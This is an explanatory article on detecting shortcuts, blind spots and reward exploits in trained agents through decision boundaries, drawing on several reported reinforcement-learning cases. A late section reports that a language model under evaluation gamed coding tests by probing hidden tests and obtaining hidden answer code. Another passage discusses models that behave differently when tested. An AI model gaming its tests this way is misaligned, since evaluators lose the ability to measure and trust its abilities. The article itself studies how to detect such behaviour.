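# Detecting flawed or spurious strategies in trained agents by inspecting their decision boundaries

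## Policies, decision boundaries and the ways a strategy can be flawed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. It ends up with a strategy that nobody wrote down. Its developers can see that the strategy earns a high score, but they cannot tell why from the score. The agent may follow a cue that merely accompanied the goal in training, ignore something that ought to change its behaviour, or collect its reward through a bug.

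One way to find such flaws is to look for situations where the agent's choice changes and work out which features change it. Any strategy divides the possible situations into areas where the agent acts differently, and the borders between these areas show what the agent responds to. A small maze is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### A T-shaped maze

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses a version of the T-maze, an old test of memory for artificial agents. The agent starts at the foot of the T, where it sees a green or purple signal. It then walks along a corridor, wide enough to have an upper and a lower side, to the crossbar, which has a green goal at its upper end and a purple goal at its lower end. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step. It can always observe its own location,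 but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, which here means the agent's location and the colour of the signal. The *actions* are the moves up, down, left and right. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each move. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. The notation π(s) = a means that policy π chooses action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less.

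The *training distribution* is the set of states that occur during training and how often each occurs. The designers determine part of it when they choose how long the corridor is or how often the signal is green, and the agent's behaviour determines the rest. Once the agent has settled on a route, for example, it stops visiting cells off that route. An image classifier trained on a fixed set of photographs does not affect its training distribution in this way.

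### Decision regions and their borders

The *decision region* of action a is the set of states in which the policy picks a, or {s : π(s) = a}. If the policy picks exactly one action in each state, the regions don't overlap and together they cover every state. The *decision boundary* is the border between two regions, where a small change in state changes the chosen action. For continuous states, *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) defines the boundary between two regions as the set of points in the closure of both, meaning points that have states from each region arbitrarily close to them.

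Pokou states these definitions for optimal policies in problems such as stock control and queueing, where the regions tend to be few and their borders simple. The definition of a region also applies to policies that are not optimal. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses it for any trained agent, and sorts frames of Atari video games by the action the agent picks in each. But a neural network's regions are not guaranteed to be few, or their borders smooth.

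A maze made of separate cells has no states arbitrarily close to one another. For such cases, Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, defines the boundary as the set of neighbouring pairs of states in which the policy picks different actions. Someone has to decide which states count as neighbours, and that choice affects what an inspector can learn. If two states are neighbours when the agent's location differs by one cell, the inspector will find only that the agent turns at the crossbar, as expected. If two states are also neighbours when the location is the same and only the signal differs, the inspector can check whether switching the signal between green and purple at the end of the corridor switches the action between up and down, as it does for a sound policy.

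A *counterfactual state* is a state deliberately changed so that it falls on the other side of a decision boundary. Huber and colleagues start from a real state s and a different action a', then change s as little as possible to reach a state s' in which the agent picks a'. In their Pacman example, an agent takes a detour to a pill, and it is unclear whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the short path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the short path, so the ghost accounts for the detour.

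Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Pokou notes that if these values vary continuously with the state, an optimal policy's border between actions a and b can only lie where Q\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, b), meaning the two actions are equally good. With only two actions to choose from, a mistake close to this border therefore loses little return, so a trained agent whose border is slightly off is usually not a concern. A border that follows the wrong feature altogether is more serious because it can put states far from the ideal border on the wrong side.

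### Policies with probabilities, and agents with memory

Deep reinforcement learning policies usually output a probability for every action (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*). The boundary between two actions is the set of states where both are equally likely and no other action is more likely. If the agent has only two actions, each has a probability of one half there.

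An agent that samples its actions from the policy's probabilities can act differently on two visits to the same state, so a change in a single observed action does not prove that the agent has crossed a decision boundary. Detecting a crossing requires comparing the probabilities or many repeated draws. A feature can also affect the agent without moving it across a boundary. If changing a signal lowers the probability of "up" from 0.99 to 0.70, the preferred action is still "up", but the agent has responded to the signal.

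Decision boundaries need more care when a task requires memory. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) defines the state of a T-maze as the agent's position and the layout, which determines where the treasure is. At the junction the agent observes only its position, so a policy that depends only on the current observation must act the same way there whatever the layout, and it will be right half the time. *MATE* (2026) modifies the maze so that a correct run is worth 1.0, and gives 0.5 as the expected return of the best memoryless policy.

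Agents that do better typically carry a hidden state h, an internal summary of the past that the network updates at each step. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the policy as π(a | o, h), the probability of action a given the current observation o and the hidden state h. For these agents, the state includes the history, which in the maze is the whole sequence of signals, locations and moves so far. The decision boundary therefore separates one set of histories from another.

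So an inspector can't find out whether the signal matters by editing the agent's view at the junction, because the signal isn't in that view. If the inspector instead changes the signal at the start and lets the agent walk, the agent may walk along the other side of the corridor, and then both the signal and the agent's location will have changed. To isolate the signal, the inspector has to set it by hand while holding the location fixed. Researchers call this an *intervention*.

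### Shortcuts

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who wrote mainly about image classifiers. They sort decision rules by which data the rules work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples drawn in the same way. Shortcuts work on both but fail on examples that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. In their toy problem, the task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in one of the other two corners. A rule can solve the problem using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.

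For an agent, a *shortcut* is a decision rule that works in training because some feature happens to occur with the intended one, and fails when the two no longer occur together. The coincidence can come from the environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse searching mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese. Delfosse and colleagues apply Geirhos's term to agents that play the video game Pong and can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

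The agent can also create the coincidence itself, as in the T-maze. Suppose the agent has learned to move up at once on a green signal and down at once on a purple one, and then to keep to that side of the corridor. From the second step on, being on the upper side means that the signal was green, so the agent can choose its goal by location without using the signal. In the terms of Suau and colleagues, signal and location together are the smallest set of variables that suffices in every state, but location alone suffices in the states this policy visits. They call the effect policy confounding because the policy itself creates the correlation between location and goal. If the agent is pushed from the upper side to the lower one halfway along, it heads for the wrong goal, even though the task has not changed.

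The flaw appears as a decision boundary that follows the wrong feature. At the end of the corridor, the flawed policy separates states by position (upper or lower), whereas a sound policy separates them by color (green or purple). Both policies choose the same actions in the states the agent normally reaches.

A related term is *goal misgeneralization*, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses for an agent that keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider it similar to shortcut learning, except that the agent behaves as if it had learned a shortcut reward and not merely a shortcut rule. The mouse that navigates expertly to an empty corner fits both descriptions.

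### Blind spots

A *blind spot* is a feature that should affect the agent's choice but does not. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the term for the states in which the agent errs because its training environment did not match the world. Both uses describe the same failure, the first by the missing feature and the second by the states where it causes errors. Their example is a car trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, a scene with an ambulance looks identical to the agent to the same scene without one, although it should pull over only when the ambulance is there. In their formal definition, a simulator state is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like it.

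The cause may be in the agent's inputs. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) uses a simulated colour-blind agent that cannot tell green from red. An agent that similarly could not tell the T-maze's signals apart could do no better than guess. More practice in the simulator would not help, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out for the car. Alternatively, the input may contain the feature, but training gave the agent no reason to use it. If every training run had started with a green signal, "always go up" would have been a perfect policy, and the agent would not have needed to learn what purple means.

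If an agent ignores a feature, no decision boundary separates states that differ only in it, so changing that feature alone doesn't change the action. An agent may ignore a feature only in some states. The agent that has come to choose by location, for example, responds to the signal at the first step but ignores it at the last, so it has both a shortcut and a blind spot. The two often occur together, because relying on one cue makes it easy to ignore another, but either can occur alone. An agent can rely on a misleading cue while still giving some weight to the right one, and it can miss an ambulance without relying on another cue instead.

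A strategy can ignore a feature without being flawed. Geirhos and colleagues observe that an object recogniser should ignore where the object sits in the picture, and that the harm comes from ignoring too much. Calling something a blind spot therefore assumes a view of what the task requires. That view is easy to defend in the maze, because signal and location determine everything that matters about reward and movement, but anyone assessing a car on a public road has to argue for it.

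### Environment exploits

An *environment exploit* is a strategy that earns reward through a bug or omission in the environment or its scoring, without doing the intended task. Suppose the programmer of the T-maze forgot to end the run when the agent reaches a goal, and the agent gets the +1 every time it enters. A capable agent will remember the signal, walk to the correct goal, and then keep stepping out and back in until the run ends. Each round trip earns 1, minus 0.2 for the two steps.

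In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) call such cases reward hacking and divide them by whether the reward is flawed or the environment is too loosely constrained. The usual repair for a flawed reward is to rewrite it, and for a loose environment to fix the bug and enforce the rule everybody had assumed. They concede that the line is fuzzy, because the reward and environment jointly specify the task. For example, one could as easily call the forgotten ending a scoring error as a missing rule of the maze.

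Geirhos and colleagues classify reward hacking as a shortcut, which is true in a loose sense, but it is useful to separate it from other shortcuts here because it leaves different traces. The looping agent's boundary correctly divides green from purple at the end of the corridor. Pushing the agent from one side of the boundary to the other will not expose a misleading cue, because the agent is using the right features to pursue a defective reward. A map of the decision regions will show that the agent steps back from the goal after reaching it, but only someone who knows the maze's purpose can tell that this is wrong.

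### Why the training score does not settle the matter

All these flaws are compatible with an excellent score, and Pokou gives an identity that helps to explain why. Let ℓ(s) be the return lost by taking the policy's action in state s instead of the best one, assuming optimal play afterwards. Let J(π) be the policy's expected return, J(π\*) that of an optimal policy, and γ the factor, just below 1, by which each further step discounts a reward. Then

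J(π\*) − J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × the average of ℓ(s) over the states that π visits,

where the average gives more weight to states visited often and early. A state that the policy never visits has weight zero, whatever the agent would do there. In the T-maze the agent that chooses by location would make an error worth nearly 2 points if it ever stood on the lower side with a green signal behind it. Left to itself it never does, so the error costs nothing and the shortfall is zero.

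Training also does little to constrain a policy in states that turn up rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a training maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (reaching the corner) is also optimal for the true goal (reaching the cheese), so the maze provides no signal against the proxy. Suppose a fraction α of the training mazes are distinguishing and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is optimal for the proxy in every maze loses nothing on the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 on each of the others, so it loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, this policy meets the stopping criterion even though it heads for the corner.

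With α and ε both at 0.01, the policy gives up at most 1% of the attainable return in training. On a set of mazes where 99% are distinguishing and each of those allows a loss of more than 0.5, the theorem permits a shortfall of more than 0.495. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. It doesn't model which policy a given learning method will produce, so a high training score isn't evidence of a flaw either.

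Testing on new mazes of the same kind does not help, because they share the coincidence. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about pictures of stars and moons. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, the results cannot reveal whether the model uses shape or location. A test in which shape and location indicate different answers can reveal this.

The score fails to reveal exploits for a different reason. The identity above measures loss against the reward as the programmer implemented it, and by that measure the looping agent may well be optimal, with ℓ equal to zero in every state, visited or not. Its score will even exceed that of an agent that walks to the goal and stops. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that engineers must log measures of the real task separately from the training reward. For the maze, it would be enough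 to count the runs in which the agent reached the right goal and stayed there.

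## Reported cases of agents exploiting quirks of their environment

Both environment exploits and real skill can produce high scores, so people have mostly found exploits by watching what the agent does. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, and many of these accounts involve exploits. Ten come from the public record, and researchers contributed the other 16. The collection continues *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered similar stories about artificial evolution, where programs and simulated creatures change through random variation and selection.

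These reports rarely include a map of the agent's decisions, but most describe the behaviour in enough detail to judge whether one would have exposed the exploit. Some agents make choices that no sound agent would make, while others make choices that look ordinary, and the fault appears only in how the environment responds.

### Exploits that show in the agent's choices

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets beside the course, not for progress along it, and they assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets reappear some time after they are knocked over, and it drove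 in a wide circle, timed to hit each target as it reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) explains the incentive in terms of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that, leaving discounting aside, the shaping reward equals the change in some quantity that depends only on the state. If that quantity were the boat's progress towards the finish, a boat going in a circle would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, and a full circle would earn nothing. The points for targets don't cancel in this way, so the boat earns points for three more targets with every circle in the lagoon.

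Anyone watching a single run can see that something is wrong, and a map of the agent's decisions would also show it. At the mouth of the lagoon, the agent turns back in when it should steer for the finish. An inspector could also remove the three targets and leave everything else in place. If the boat then changed course, the inspector would know that it had been following the targets.

Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge found a similar source of repeated reward. The challenge consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army that is supposed to destroy its enemy. To make learning easier, the designers rewarded the agents for damage, measured as lost hit points or shield points. But the units of one faction, the Protoss, regenerate their shields, so agents could keep earning reward from a Protoss enemy as long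 as it stayed alive. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover and then shoot them down again.

An inspector could find this flaw by comparing two states that differ only in the shield strength of a Protoss unit within range. A sound agent should be at least as ready to attack when the shield is down as when it is up. If the agents behaved as Samvelyan describes, they would tend to hold fire when the shield was down and attack once it had regenerated. Their decision boundary would then depend on the right feature, but with attacking and waiting swapped. In his account, Samvelyan doesn't mention such a test or say how the team first noticed the flaw.

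Dharna and colleagues recount a stranger case from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of a randomly generated dungeon. Getting there takes fighting, planning and careful use of supplies, and earlier methods often failed. Klissarov and colleagues added a reward based on a large language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game. Their agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, which nobody had managed before.

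The recorded runs showed that the agent spent all its time on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold makes the player's character hallucinate, and the game then displays each monster as a new, randomly chosen one at every step. The environment counted the task as complete when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent, and often enough a nearby monster was displayed with that symbol.

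Inspecting the agent's choices state by state would have revealed the odd behavior, because the agent looks for a mold when it should look for the stairs. Explaining the behavior would be harder. The detour might be a harmless habit or a way of getting food, and an inspector would have to know how the environment checks for success to see why it worked. The inspector could test the hallucination's role by switching it off just before a success and leaving the monsters where they are, which would make the success disappear. A simpler safeguard is to record the dungeon level on which each success occurs. The Oracle never lives on the first level, so every success there is false.

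Earlier agents in the same environment had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the reward derived from the language model made their agent explore more thoroughly and reach rarer parts of the game. If they are right, weaker agents' failure to find exploits in an environment is poor evidence that it has none.

An OpenAI experiment with the building game Minecraft suggests that an agent's earlier training, as well as its ability, affects whether it exploits such quirks. The researchers trained a model to imitate human players from videos, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining particular items. The agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on the item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The reward function counted the item as obtained, although the agent could not use it. A version that had trained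 further on the first few minutes of human games, when players gather wood and make simple tools, did not develop this habit. The researchers hypothesize that it already had a strong tendency to craft things properly.

The Minecraft glitch was also a poor way to earn reward, because an agent with a phantom crafting table cannot make a pickaxe and so misses the larger rewards that come later. More training might correct this kind of exploit, in which the agent is stuck on a suboptimal policy, but it would only entrench an exploit that is the best available policy under a faulty reward, as circling in the lagoon may have been.

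### Exploits that the choices alone do not reveal

In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a version of the shooting game Doom without letting it practise in the game itself. They first trained two neural networks to imitate Doom. One compressed each frame into a short code, and the other predicted how the code would change from step to step. The agent then practised inside this learned simulator, which can take much less computation than running the original environment. It was supposed to learn to survive monsters that shoot fireballs.

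Dharna and colleagues describe early experiments in which the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved to make it disappear, which no movement does in Doom. The trick worked because the simulator's predictions determined what happened next, and they were wrong in situations unlike those it had learned from. The agent also had access to the simulator's internal memory, which a player of the real game never sees, and this made the faulty situations easier to find.

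A map of the agent's decisions would probably have made its strategy look sound. An agent that dodges fireballs should change direction when one starts to form, and an agent that extinguishes them does the same. In both cases the decision boundary depends on the fireball, which is the right feature. The strategies differ in the next frame, where the fireball either flies past or vanishes. To find the exploit, an inspector has to check the simulator against the real game, for instance by running the same policy in both and comparing the scores.

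The Q\*bert case is harder still, because nobody involved could explain it. In this Atari game, the player hops between cubes and must change the colour of every one without being caught by an enemy. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents to play it using an evolution strategy. The method makes 798 copies of a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, adds a little random noise to each copy, and lets each play one game. It then moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies, and repeats. Because it selects copies only by their final score, the method favours anything that raises that score.

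One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then began jumping between cubes in what looked like a random pattern. Instead of the game moving on to the second level, the cubes started to blink and the agent's score rose to almost a million within the time limit. The researchers noticed this while watching the agents play and wrote that they did not know why it happened. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, commented in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that it "certainly doesn't look right", though he had not seen the adapted version's code.

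The score table could have suggested the bug to a careful reader. The researchers tested each agent 30 times, starting each game with a different number of idle steps. The best Q\*bert agent averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the agents from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A spread that large suggests two very different outcomes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent that exploited the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 games. Eight games at just under a million points and 22 at a few thousand would produce almost exactly that average.

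Mapping the agent's decisions probably would not have explained the bug. The map would show which cube the agent jumps to for each arrangement of the screen, but the jumps already looked random to people watching. The trigger for the blinking is inside the game's code and may not be visible on the screen. Comparing the eight successful games with the other 22 would be more useful, because all 30 used the same network and differed only in how they started. The aim would be to find the point where the outcome changes, which may not coincide with a revealing change in the agent's choices.

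A different Q\*bert agent from the same experiments waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy jumped after it. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat this over and over. The researchers had chosen not to end a run at the first death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives, as this one did. An inspector could have found the trick by moving the enemy one cube closer and seeing the agent switch from hopping to jumping off.

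StarCraft agents found a second exploit, which could mislead an inspector who watched only the reward. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments, without the extra reward for damage, the reward kept rising and the team thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over the army and fought quite well. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the edge of the area.

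If an inspector drew the decision regions from records of what the units did in each state, much of the data would describe the built-in player and look like competent fighting. The inspector would have to query the trained networks directly to see that they mostly chose to walk to the edge, which reveals the exploit.

### What a collection of cases can establish

The cases here have varied causes: a badly chosen bonus, a success check that read only a symbol, errors in a learned simulator, an unexplained bug, and a gap between a game and the software wrapped around it. Dharna and colleagues point out that different training methods produce similar exploits. An evolutionary method produced a six-legged robot that flipped over and moved on its back without using its feet. Years later, a method that combines reinforcement learning with a search for varied behaviour produced a simulated humanoid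 that slid along on its hips, after the researchers removed the rule that ended a run when it fell. This suggests that the opportunity for an exploit often lies in the environment and does not depend on one learning algorithm.

The collections cannot show how often exploits occur. The call for contributions to the 2026 collection asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, especially ones that could seem unsafe, and the editors also approached colleagues who they believed had such a story. Nobody was asked about experiments in which nothing odd happened, so the rate of exploits can't be calculated. Many exploits also go unpublished because, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* observes, researchers tend to fix the bug, refocus the experiment and move on. Asking for surprising stories makes exploits look more common than they are, while the unpublished cases make them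 look rarer, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", which may well be true, but 26 stories selected for being surprising can't establish it.

Some reports do give a rate, such as the eight Q\*bert games out of 30 or the 40% of attempts in NetHack, but each rate describes one trained agent in one environment. Measuring how often agents in general cheat requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of every attempt. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites ImpossibleBench as a benchmark that does this for coding agents, using tasks whose tests an agent can pass only by breaking a rule.

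Details can also change when a story is retold. Dharna and colleagues, who made a point of checking their accounts, describe CoastRunners as an Atari game in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard research collection. In its original post, OpenAI instead names Universe, its own software for training agents. The discrepancy doesn't affect the lesson about the lagoon, but it is a reason to use first-hand accounts where they exist.

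A more serious limitation is that people can report only the exploits they notice. The boat was on fire, the Q\*bert score was absurd, and the NetHack agent did far better than anything before it. The StarCraft team saw the reward rising and had no reason to suspect a problem until they looked at what the agents were doing. An exploit that produced a believable score and ordinary-looking behaviour would be missing from both collections, and its score would be accepted as a genuine result.

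### What exploits do to a measurement: GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much such exploits can affect a result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

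METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate.

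The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement.

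A test that fails to detect cheating records it as success. If METR had detected no cheating, it would have obtained roughly the higher figure of over 270 hours, about 24 times its standard estimate of 11.3 hours. Any cheating it missed also raises the standard estimate, and METR has no direct way of knowing how many cases it missed.

METR relied instead on benchmark results that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that their review did not change its conclusions.

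The inflated figure of 270 hours would have looked suspicious by itself here. Transformer puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, so 270 hours would have implied an extraordinary jump. But a model that cheated less often, or only on a few of the longest tasks, might have raised its estimate from 11 hours to 20, which would have looked like ordinary progress.

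## What the position of a boundary can and cannot prove

An agent with a flawed strategy can still get an ordinary score, so an inspector has to examine the agent's choices directly. If the agent has only two inputs, the inspector can work out by hand how much those choices reveal.

The agent stands at a junction. Let g be the side the goal is on, +1 for right and −1 for left. There is also a lamp on each side, one of them lit, and c is the side of the lit lamp, again +1 or −1. The agent goes right if

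w_g × g + w_c × c > 0

and left otherwise. The weights w_g and w_c are numbers that it acquires in training. In every training run the lit lamp is on the goal's side, so g = c.

### Three rules with the same score

Because g = c in training, the sum equals (w_g + w_c) × g, and the agent turns the right way whenever its two weights add up to more than zero. An agent with weights (1, 0) follows the goal, one with (0, 1) follows the lamp, and one with (0.6, 0.4) uses both. All three score 100% in training.

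*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. In its examples from medical imaging, language processing and genomics, such models behaved very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats underspecification as a matter of degree that depends on how many ways of fitting the data lead to different predictions elsewhere.

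A cue-conflict test puts the goal on the right and lights the left lamp, so g = +1 and c = −1. An inspector can also vary c by changing the lamp's brightness while keeping the goal on the right. At c = 0 both lamps are off, and at c = −2 the left lamp is twice as bright as in training.

| Weights (w_g, w_c) | Sum in training, g = c = +1 | Sum in conflict, g = +1, c = −1 | Turn in conflict | Value of c at which the agent starts to turn left |
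|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | right | none |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | left (wrong) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 | right | −1.5 |

The conflict test catches the agent that follows the lamp, but the other two pass. Locating the boundary separates them, because the mixed agent turns left once the left lamp reaches 1.5 times its training brightness. With the goal on the right, the boundary lies at c = −w_g / w_c, so its position gives the ratio of the weights. The inspector can use that ratio to predict failures in untested situations. If the goal is only half as far to the right (g = 0.5) and the left lamp has its training brightness, the mixed agent's sum is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and it turns the wrong way.

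Training may leave the outcome of the conflict test to chance. In conflict, the sum is w_g − w_c. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because the two inputs are always equal in training, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its random starting value.

Suppose instead that the lamp is occasionally wrong in training. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analysed this case for classifiers whose rule has the same form. One feature always equals the correct answer, and a cue agrees with it with probability p. The classifier with the widest margin between the classes gives the cue no weight, and gradient descent would reach that classifier after unlimited training. But the first step of gradient descent raises the cue's weight by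 2p − 1 for every 1 it adds to the other feature's weight, or 0.8 when p = 0.9. Later steps correct this very slowly, because they shrink along with the error. The cue's share of influence falls only as 1 / ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time.

Nagarajan and colleagues found the same tendency in neural networks. They duplicated the images in which the cue agreed with the answer until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. When the cue's strength and reliability changed, performance fell more in networks trained on this set than in networks trained on equal numbers of both kinds of image. Training is therefore likely to produce mixed weights, which a pass-or-fail test can easily miss.

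Adding tests narrows down the rules an agent might be following, but more than one may remain. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a language model can react to signs of being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that its policy belongs to a class of policies that behave alike in those tests.

### What it costs to find a boundary

Once the inspector has a state on each side of a boundary, bisection can locate it in a few tests. With the goal on the right, the mixed agent goes right at c = 0 and left at c = −2, so the boundary lies in an interval of length 2. At the midpoint, c = −1, the agent goes right, so the boundary must be between −2 and −1. Each further test halves the interval, which after ten tests is 2 / 1,024, or about 0.002, wide. If the agent chooses partly at random, the inspector needs to sample its choice several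 times at each point.

Bisection finds one crossing, though there may be more. If a neural network's choice switches from right to left and back again between two states, the agent acts the same way at both ends, so the inspector has no reason to look in between.

An inspector who has no such pair of states may have to sample at random. Suppose the agent goes wrong in a region that makes up one in a thousand of the states the inspector draws from. The chance that 1,000 draws all miss it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The inspector needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once, and about 3 million if the region makes up only one in a million of the states.

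Trying every combination soon becomes impractical too. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give over a million. With ten features, changing one at a time from a single starting situation takes ten more tests, and changing every pair takes another 45. These tests will miss a fault that appears only when three features change together.

Getting the agent into the revealing state can also be hard. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an environment where that state lies at the end of a chain of n steps, and one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Random behaviour reaches it with probability on the order of 1/2^n, which for n = 20 is about one run in a million. A policy that always takes the right action reaches it every time, and an inspector who can set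 the state by hand can skip the chain.

These drawbacks are a reason to choose test cases close to where the correct answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes this for language models. Experts make small edits to an existing test example, and the model passes only if it answers every version correctly. The edited examples surround the correct boundary, so an error shows that the model's boundary differs from the correct one.

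### Features that nobody suspects

So far the inspector has known to vary the lamp, but in practice someone has to work out which feature to vary. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a T-maze where the floor type, grass or sand, always matched the side where a reward pill lay. Watching the agent collect the pill revealed nothing wrong, and the problem appeared only when they moved the pill independently of the floor. They caution that identifying the misleading feature, here the floor, can be a much harder task.

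Their experiment also suggests that the best way to address this problem is to vary the feature that ought to matter, which the inspector knows from the task. If the goal moves from right to left while the right lamp stays lit, an agent that follows the lamp keeps turning right. The inspector can then see that the agent isn't responding to the goal's position, even without suspecting the lamp.

The mixed agent passes this simple check, because its sum changes from 1 to −0.2 and it turns left as it should. But its boundary is in the wrong place. As the goal moves from right to left, a sound agent switches at g = 0. The mixed agent switches at about g = −0.67 when the right lamp is lit and at about +0.67 when the left one is. An inspector who saw the switching point change between runs could infer that some other feature was affecting the choice.

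Automated methods can do part of the search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that favour mazes with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's return and the best attainable return. Researchers don't have to identify the misleading goal first, because a mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere. When the mouse was trained on randomly drawn mazes instead, it kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods prevented this when only 1% did.

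The regret-based methods depend on a good estimate of the best attainable return. In a harder task with keys and chests, a poor estimate made one of them do worse than random sampling. The methods also depend on what the maze generator can produce. When the training set contained no revealing mazes, the search succeeded only if its random edits could create some.

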